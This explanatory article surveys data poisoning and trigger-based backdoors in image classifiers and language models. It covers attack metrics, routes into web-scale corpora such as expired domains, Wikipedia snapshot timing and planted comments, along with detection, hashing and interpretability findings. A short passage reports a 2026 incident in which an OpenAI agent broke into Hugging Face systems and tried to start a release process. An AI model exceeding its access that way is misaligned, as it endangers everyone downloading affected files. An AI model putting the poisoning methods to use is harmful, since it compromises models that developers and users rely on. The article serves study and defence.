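# Data poisoning of training sets: how trigger-based backdoors are planted and how they are detected

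## What a backdoor planted through training data is

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. An attacker can use it to build a backdoor, which is a learned link between a cue (the trigger) and a response (the target behaviour), both chosen by the attacker. The model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. When it does, an image classifier might take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, or a chatbot might answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers first demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. Much of the work has since moved to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because they train on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

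Developers test a model on inputs that almost never contain the trigger, because only the attacker knows it. A backdoored model can therefore pass every ordinary test.

### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, and a number called the loss measures the gap. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

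Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight the amount by which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this update many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't check who wrote an example or why, so a planted example changes the weights in the same way as an ordinary one.

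The corpus is the whole collection of training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Developers split a corpus of that size into many files, called shards, for storage and parallel loading. A shard counts as poisoned if it contains even one poisoned document.

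Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a very large general corpus. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent through fine-tuning on example conversations, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Two aims and three measures

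Write D for a clean training set of N examples and P for the n examples that the attacker plants. The developer trains on the union of the two:

D′ = D ∪ P, with n much smaller than N

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, n / (N + n), where n is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text.

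What the attacker hopes to get out of this is a model with two modes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional rule, where x is the prompt and y the answer:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) otherwise

So the attacker has two aims, the target behaviour on triggered inputs and normal conduct on all others. The attack success rate measures the former: it is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. For a classifier, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

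Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the trained model, T the function that adds the trigger, t the target label and y the true label. The condition y ≠ t leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway, since those would count as free successes.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the target behaviour was a switch from English to German. Attack success was how often the model switched to German after the trigger, clean accuracy was how often it stayed in English without a trigger, and near-trigger accuracy was how often it stayed in English after a similar but wrong one. All three measures range from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants all three to be high. Because a language model samples its words,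 the same triggered prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the success rate depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

Near-trigger accuracy matters because someone can accidentally set off a backdoor that fires on look-alikes of its trigger. The precision of real backdoors seems to vary a good deal, and high accuracy on one set of look-alikes doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. Souly and colleagues found high near-trigger accuracy with their look-alike cues. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead built cues from random subsets of the true trigger's tokens, and in a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models in the same test were less susceptible.

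Clean accuracy has a similar weakness, because staying in English is only a small part of a chatbot's normal behavior. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows for several measures of clean performance to be used together.

### The image classifiers of 2017

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began by planting a backdoor in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a small mark of bright pixels in a corner, and gave each copy the label of the next digit up, so that a marked 3 was labeled 4. After training, the network gave more than 99% of marked test digits the label the attackers had chosen. Its error on unmarked digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network, so comparing the two on ordinary digits would not have revealed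 the backdoor.

They repeated the attack on a detector of US road signs, which then misidentified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector misread a photograph of it.

The attacker in these experiments had more power than someone who can only plant data, though. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest firm that trains the network for a customer, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. They also stressed that the attack succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, far more than an outsider could plausibly plant in a web-scale corpus.

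Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can add only a few examples. They attacked a face-recognition system with a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data, labeled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained system identified every new noisy copy as that other person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

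The five planted images were a tiny share of the 600,000 in the set, but they made up roughly 1% of the images labeled with the target's name, because the average person had fewer than 500 pictures. The backdoor worked only for one photograph and slight variations of it. A trigger that works on any face, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, needed around 50 planted images to succeed about 90% of the time. Success also depended heavily on the choice of trigger. When the glasses were faded in the training images so that people would overlook them, 57 images were enough for one style, while a large version of another style reached a success rate of only 7.25%.

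Chen and colleagues also tested "wrong keys" (other glasses or other photographs), and none of them set off the backdoor. This test was the forerunner of near-trigger accuracy.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

In both of these studies the planted images had wrong labels, such as a 3 labeled as a 4 or one person's face labeled with another's name. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning, and anyone who looks at the poisoned images can spot it. To find such images, Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and sorted the images by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned.

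Those figures can also illustrate three measures of a detector's performance. Recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here about 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags, here 280 of 49,900, or about 0.6%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 20 of 300, or about 7%. Even with a false positive rate below 1%, the detector flags 14 clean images for every poisoned one, because clean images are far more numerous. The result is still decent for raising an alarm, since a person can look through 300 images in an afternoon and would easily notice a picture of something else labeled as a bird. It is poor for cleaning the training set, because about 80 poisoned images remain.

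An attacker who expects such a check will want every label to be correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. Adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class barely works. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. When a picture of a bird is labeled "bird", the network can learn the label from the bird itself, so the trigger adds almost nothing. They therefore altered the images slightly, so that a person still sees a bird but the image is hard for a network to classify. A network trained on these images relies on the trigger instead.

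According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), correct-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate than wrong-label attacks and have a lower success rate. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an exception, a correct-label backdoor planted with examples that made up 0.05% of the training set, by an attacker who had seen only representative examples of the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) states that label checks can expose wrong-label poison, while correct-label poison calls for methods that examine the network's internal representations of its inputs.

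Pretraining text has no labels in this sense, because the next token serves as the label. The distinction still applies loosely, since any reader would notice a document that breaks off into gibberish after the trigger, while fluent prose with a slight slant looks normal.

### What else goes under the name of poisoning

Much of the earlier work on poisoning aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy. Turner and colleagues note that this tends to succeed only against simpler models, such as linear classifiers, because a large network can memorise the planted outliers and still do well on clean data. When it succeeds, an ordinary accuracy test shows the damage. Poisoning can also target a few specific inputs without a trigger.

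In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that needs control of both training data and test inputs, because the attacker must first plant the link and later get the trigger in front of the model. This description fits the stickers and sunglasses, but it fits language models less well. Fendley and colleagues also count attacks whose trigger is a name or a whole topic, which ordinary users will mention without any action by the attacker.

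Prompt injection happens while a model is in use. Someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when that text becomes part of its input. The weights don't change, so a new conversation without the hostile text is unaffected. A backdoor, by contrast, is stored in the weights, so copies of the model contain it too. In principle, the same web page could poison a training set if a crawler collects it and act as a prompt injection if an agent opens it.

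An attacker with access to the model can change its weights directly. Both NIST and Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, a term that also covers tampering with the training procedure. In *BadNets*, for example, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, then multiplied the weights leading into those neurons. This strengthened the backdoor but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Fendley and colleagues rightly complain that many papers use "poisoning" for both data and model attacks. A reader who wants to know what an attacker can do by planting a web page should first check whether the experimenters changed only the data.

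### Who can attack, and who can inspect what

The weakest attacker is an outsider who publishes web pages and hopes that a developer will collect them. This attacker controls the content of a few documents but has no control over the training. A data supplier has more direct access to the training data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web. An insider on the data team can add poisoned examples directly, and Chen and colleagues had such an insider in mind when they limited the number of examples to between five and a few dozen. Someone can also introduce poison unknowingly by including a tainted dataset.

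Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. Turner and colleagues mostly assumed an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training procedure, arguing that most projects use the same standard ones. Results under that assumption may not hold for an outsider who has to guess.

On the defending side, the tools available depend on what a person holds:

| Who | What they can examine | What they usually lack |
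|---|---|---|
| Developer who trains the model | Data, training run, weights, outputs | The trigger, and a reliable history of each document |
| Curator or supplier of a dataset | The data | The models that others train on it |
| User who downloads a model's files | Weights and outputs | The data and the training run |
| Customer of a hosted model | Outputs | Everything else |

Published detectors often require more than the person in a given row of the table has. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who wanted to scan a model using only its files, object that existing methods often require known examples of the backdoor, knowledge of the target behaviour, or the training of an additional model. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that cause abnormal behaviour, needs none of these in principle. It has worked on classifiers with few output classes. Modern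 language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so a search for a trigger of only five tokens has more than 10²² candidates.

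## How poisoned data gets into a training set

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poisoned examples already in the training set. An outside attacker has to get them there first, without access to the developer's machines and often without knowing which pages the developer will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that earlier research had mostly skipped this step, and they described two cheap ways to do it.

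### Lists of web addresses

Datasets with hundreds of millions of images take up a lot of storage and raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers often publish only a web address and caption for each image. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-400M, with roughly 400 million captioned images, works this way. After publication, a site's owner can replace the image at a listed address. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later downloader see different content at the same address.

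An attacker can poison some datasets by buying expired domain names, without breaking into anything. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of links to images on other people's websites. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and replace the images. In August 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains, as were 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 dataset of faces. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets are exposed too, because domains can expire while the list is being compiled. COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images.

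This matters only if people still download the old lists. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged incoming requests, answering each with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are already in the published list. To test whether images alone were enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither kind of attack used a trigger, so the results show that someone who buys domains can change a model's behavior,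 but not that they can plant a backdoor.

Maintainers can fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. Six of the affected datasets now include these hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

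However, the hash check also discards a lot of harmless data. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites often resize and re-encode images, and a strict check rejects these along with any poisoned ones. Hashes also only help if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already included hashes, but nearly all the scripts written to download them did not check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

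### Encyclopedia snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The English snapshots start on fixed dates and copy articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when an article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made shortly before then has a fair chance of ending up in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

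"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The researchers based this on 18 months of public edit records and made no edits themselves. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker's accounts or limit the number of edits, and the researchers expect that such measures would keep a real attacker well below that figure. It also assumes only one attempt per article, which makes it too low for an attacker who keeps trying on a few chosen pages. For the other languages studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

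*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) converts this into a share of a whole pretraining corpus. It puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data used to train OLMo, an open language model whose corpus is called Dolma, and multiplies:

6.5% × 4.3% ≈ 0.27%

This number is rough because the calculation treats the 6.5%, a share of articles, as a share of tokens. The 4.3% may also be far too high for current corpora. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. A share of documents isn't the same as a share of text, but with that figure the attack would reach about 0.004% of the documents. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, as Souly and colleagues found, this is still plenty, because 6.5% of Wikipedia's millions of articles is far more than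 that.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies for Wikipedia's snapshots. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit, since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. The second is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism by a factor of five. Neither remedy would catch an edit that looks fine to a human moderator. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness when told of it, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

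### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from other sources. Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3. It has no moderators to revert malicious edits and no trusted original to compare against. Graf and colleagues studied how an attacker could reach many established pages at once by posting comments on them.

A posted comment is still a long way from a training set. The developer's software has to collect the page, pull the text out of it and decide that the text is worth keeping. Many studies leave this part out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, give their attacker no power except to add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of it, and simply assume that these documents arrive at random positions. Graf and colleagues instead estimated the chance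 of arriving, with an analysis they call HALFLIFE:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that an attacker can post on a page at all. The second is the chance that the comment is still there after the software has turned the page into plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. To estimate them, the researchers took real pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025, replaced the existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran these through the public Dolma 3 pipeline. Applied to 100,000 crawled pages, their percentages give the following counts:

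| Stage | What drops out | Share left from the previous stage | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Pages without comments, which the attacker can't use | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction | Menus, boilerplate and some comments | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked addresses, unusual lengths, too many symbols, repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filter | Pages that don't look like English | 40.4% | 284 |
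| Quality filter | Pages that score too low for their topic | 47.1% | 134 |
| Deduplication | Copies of other documents | No effect | 134 |

The final chance of inclusion is therefore about 0.13%. The three filters together remove about 94% of the pages whose comments came through text extraction, but they aren't built to recognize poison and remove pages for unrelated reasons. Each filter judges a whole page, and the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so whether a comment under a well-written article survives depends mostly on the article. Pages with their natural comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this didn't improve survival much.

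Deduplication made no difference, presumably because it compares whole documents and each comment was on a different page. An attacker who published the same page many times would probably do worse. After deduplication, the developer splits the corpus into shards, which removes nothing. If the developer shuffles the documents first, the poison spreads across the shards. For example, 250 poisoned documents placed at random in 1,000 shards would end up in about 220 of them.

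Advertising is one way to plant text on other people's pages, but almost none of that text reaches Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text ads, because the crawler saves a page without running the scripts that fetch them. A crawler that did run the scripts still collected no text written by an advertiser, since most ads load in a separate frame that the host page can't read.

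If each comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to comment on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. The upper part of the range seems more realistic, because their 3.4% counts every page with comments, but fewer than a quarter of those pages let people post without an account. If the attacker uses only pages that don't require an account, and these survive filtering equally well, the number rises to roughly 800,000. Spam protection on the websites' servers would raise it further, but the researchers couldn't see that protection in saved pages. For good ethical reasons, they posted only to test sites on their own machines, so they couldn't measure how many comments would stay up until a crawler collected them. Companies with private crawlers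 and stricter filters may also get quite different results from those for Dolma 3.

Some developers add another stage, in which a language model rewrites web text into cleaner prose. This tends to remove triggers. Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase several kinds of poisoned documents, about 300 of each. In the documents that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70% of cases but the trigger string in only 6.7%. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2%. Fluent claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, so rewriting is probably much less effective against a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary phrase or topic.

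Graf and colleagues also used those company claims to test whether planted comments affect a model, so their training runs measured a general bias rather than a triggered response. The bias was clear after pretraining, but in the larger models it mostly faded after clean fine-tuning.

One suggested defense is for developers to strip comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the article. Developers could also compare a page with its earlier versions to see which text is new. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people can post.

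### Public hubs, contractors and insiders

Hu and colleagues keep post-training data clean in their experiments, reasoning that developers usually curate it privately. That assumption is reasonable for a large laboratory, but smaller teams often download fine-tuning datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from public hubs such as Hugging Face. Whoever uploads a popular dataset there doesn't have to get it past a crawler or a quality filter, and people who download it may train on all of it.

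Data poisoning is more serious with coding agents, because they run commands on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

A careful reader could in principle spot the planted examples in a poisoned dataset, but a poisoned checkpoint may have been made without any. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a method called Lazarus, in which Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any training. Inspecting the training data would never reveal this kind of attack, which is called model poisoning. The attacker needs write access to the weights,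 which a compromised account or storage system could provide even for a model developed in-house.

Contractors and insiders can also skip the public stages, and an insider can add files after all the filters have run. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author describes as rough, treats insiders as a main threat and proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all data that goes into a model. This would prevent anyone from slipping in unrecorded examples and let investigators check the data if the finished model behaved strangely. The author suspects that leading companies don't do this yet. These routes have no equivalent of the $60 estimate or HALFLIFE, and it's hard to say how likely they are compared with poisoning through the web.

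### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Suppose the publisher of a shard x records its hash h = H(x). Someone who later receives a shard x′ can compute its hash and check whether

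H(x′) = h

If the two hashes match, x′ is byte-for-byte identical to x. With one hash per shard, the developer can also tell from a mismatch which shard changed.

A matching hash shows only that a shard hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it. If a malicious edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot before Wikimedia hashes it, everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the edit, and the hash still matches. Hashes therefore help against split-view poisoning, where the poison arrives after the hashing, but not against frontrunning or planted comments, where it arrives before.

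A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack, as the 1.8 million altered images in Conceptual Captions show. The person checking also needs a trustworthy copy of the recorded hash, since an attacker who can replace both the shard and its hash will pass the check. A digital signature on the list of hashes makes this harder, because the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key. But an honest publisher can unknowingly sign poisoned data.

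Besides a hash, a provenance record can state where each file came from, when someone collected it and which filters it went through. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers sign and record both training data and weights, as software companies do with their builds, so that a platform can verify which checkpoint it is running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, supports such records for their transparency but cautions that they don't establish that a model behaves safely. The records are most useful once someone suspects a problem. A developer who learns that a supplier was dishonest can look up which shards contain that supplier's data instead of searching everything.

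According to Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, AI agents can notice suspicious Lazarus-style edits to a model's weights when asked to look, but detecting them reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because the original weights already contain it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

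Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. Among the domains in Conceptual Captions with more than ten images, they found one, owned by a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M they found none, but that search was less thorough because the original images no longer existed for comparison and they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images. Their data ends in August 2022, and they didn't look for other kinds of poisoning.

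Attackers use public hubs, but the documented cases involve ordinary malicious software. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites model files on public hubs that ran hidden code as soon as a user loaded them. Hubs have responded with safer file formats and scanners, neither of which examines what a model has learned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such code is often more reliable for the attacker than a learned backdoor, which may partly explain why criminals haven't bothered with learned backdoors.

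The same work discusses the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agent gained limited permission to change source code and tried to start the automated process that builds and releases software. Hugging Face's systems blocked the attempt, and no public file changed. If the attempt had worked, a break-in at one company could have affected everyone who downloaded the altered files.

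None of these works documents a deployed model that learned a trigger from planted data. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because few users would come across a trigger. Most companies also don't publish their training data, so an outsider who noticed a strange response would struggle to trace it to a planted document.

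## How a model learns to respond to a trigger

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, and the model still performs normally on everything else. The main reason is that clean documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen response. A model with a single adjustable weight can show this effect.

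### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has to choose between normal conduct (y = 0) and the target behaviour (y = 1). Let x be 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The model gives the target behaviour the probability

p = σ(b + w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum b + w·x is the logit, a score that the function σ turns into a probability. Let b stay fixed at −4, which makes the target behaviour unlikely, and let the trigger's weight w start at zero. The probability is then 1.8% with or without the trigger. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient on w is

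∂L/∂w = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

Each term is the prediction minus the label, times the trigger feature. A clean example has x = 0, so it contributes nothing, whatever the model predicts. A poisoned example has x = 1 and y = 1, so it contributes p − 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one poisoned example per update, each update raises w by 0.5 × (1 − p):

| Poisoned updates | Logit with trigger | Target behaviour with trigger | Target behaviour without trigger |
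|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | −3.51 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 | −1.64 | 16% | 1.8% |
| 9 | −0.18 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1.58 | 83% | 1.8% |

The tenth update raises the probability above 50%, whether the ten poisoned examples are mixed with a thousand clean ones or a million. This assumes that each poisoned example produces an update of the same size in both cases, which would not hold if training on the larger corpus averaged gradients over larger batches or used a lower learning rate.

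The same formula shows why a common phrase should be harder to use as a trigger. A clean document that contains the phrase has x = 1 and y = 0, so training on it lowers w. These decreases balance the increases from poisoned documents when p equals the poisoned share of all examples containing the phrase. If nine clean documents use the phrase for every poisoned one, p settles at 10%.

In a real network, no weight belongs to the trigger alone, so training on clean text also changes the weights that carry the link between the trigger and the response, and can weaken it. This can never happen in the one-weight model, which is only an illustration. Souly and colleagues saw attack success decline slowly when they continued training a backdoored model on clean text.

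The illustration is also wrong about batches. In it, a single update on ten poisoned examples, with their gradients added up, would raise the probability to 71%, which is higher than ten separate updates would. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for further study. They don't expect the effect to matter in a realistic attack, where few poisoned documents would share a batch.

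The evidence better supports the prediction that behaviour on other inputs stays the same. Hu and colleagues found that, after pretraining, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models. After post-training, their poisoned models showed the target behaviour in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger.

### Kinds of trigger

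The feature x can stand for anything that a network is able to pick out in its input. Some triggers are much easier to search for than others:

| Trigger | What it consists of | What a detector could see |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Characters or word fragments that ordinary text almost never contains | The string itself, because it is improbable |
| Ordinary phrase or file path | Text that looks normal where it appears | An odd link between the phrase and what follows it |
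| Sentence structure or style | A grammatical pattern or manner of writing, with different words each time | A shift in grammar or style, but no repeated string |
| Topic or date | A subject or a point in time, which many different words can indicate | A link between the subject and the response |
| Combination of cues | Several cues in different parts of the input | Only the joint appearance, since each cue can look harmless |

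*GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for fine-tuning data, describes how the triggers used in attacks on language models changed. Early attacks inserted rare tokens or a fixed sentence. Later ones used particular grammatical structures, or rewrote whole sentences in a chosen style so that no single word revealed the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who scattered several triggers across the instruction and its accompanying material, and Price and colleagues, who used future events as triggers. A backdoor tied to a future event could in principle stay inactive through all testing before release.

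Hu and colleagues compared a rare string with an ordinary-looking trigger, file paths that contain a certain company's name. An attacker has to get a rare string into the model's input, for example through a web page that a coding agent will read, whereas the file path may already be on the victim's computer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, after all post-training, the path trigger produced the target behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare string. None of the test paths had appeared in the poisoned documents, so the model had generalised beyond the specific paths in those documents.

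The comparison isn't exact, because the path was part of the user's request while the rare string was in a block of attached text. But placing the string alone at a random point in the request raised its figure only to 12.5%, so its position probably explains little of the gap. The path's success is also consistent with the one-weight model, since paths with that company's name are presumably uncommon in general web text.

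One model can also hold several backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight types of backdoor in models from several families. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that triggers can strengthen one another, though less so when they are far apart in the model's internal representation of text.

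### Approximate triggers

Backdoors often activate on inputs that only resemble the trigger. An extension of the one-weight model suggests why. Suppose the trigger has three words, each with its own weight, and training has raised the logit from −4 to 4 when all three are present. If the weights are equal, each word adds about 2.67. Two words give a logit of 1.33 and a probability of 79%, and one word gives a probability of 21%. The poisoned examples always contained all three words, so training never taught the model to require all of them.

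Something similar happens in real models such as Gaperon, a family of English-French language models from the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and a different sequence makes them continue in German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried the French trigger in every word order on the 8-billion-parameter version. The correct order worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the others worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time. Only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%.

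Breaking up the words had a much larger effect. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% with the trigger intact. They think the model assembles each word from its tokens and then adds the words together, so word order shouldn't matter. That would explain most of the results but not the drop for the complete reversal, which they tentatively attribute to a conflict over word positions.

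How closely an input must match the trigger to activate a backdoor seems to depend on the model. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a trigger, backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Inexact matching helps defenders because they can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

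### Inside a backdoored model

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. A backdoor could in principle rely on a separate mechanism made from these parts, or it could activate one that the model already uses for something else.

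In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another model translate the pieces. They also made ten fake triggers for each target language, using Latin words with the same number of tokens as the real triggers.

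Their method was activation patching. They ran the model on an English passage with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first token of the French or German continuation:

Δ = log p(token | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(token | fake trigger)

A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally handle the output language, the researchers repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing passages that began in English with passages that began in the target language. They took the ten strongest heads from each test and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

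The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The expected index for two random sets of ten is below 0.01. In the model with 8 billion parameters, five heads were the same for French and six for German. Italian and Spanish, for which the developers had planted no trigger, relied on many of the same heads, so these heads aren't a by-product of the poisoning. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack existing language circuits.

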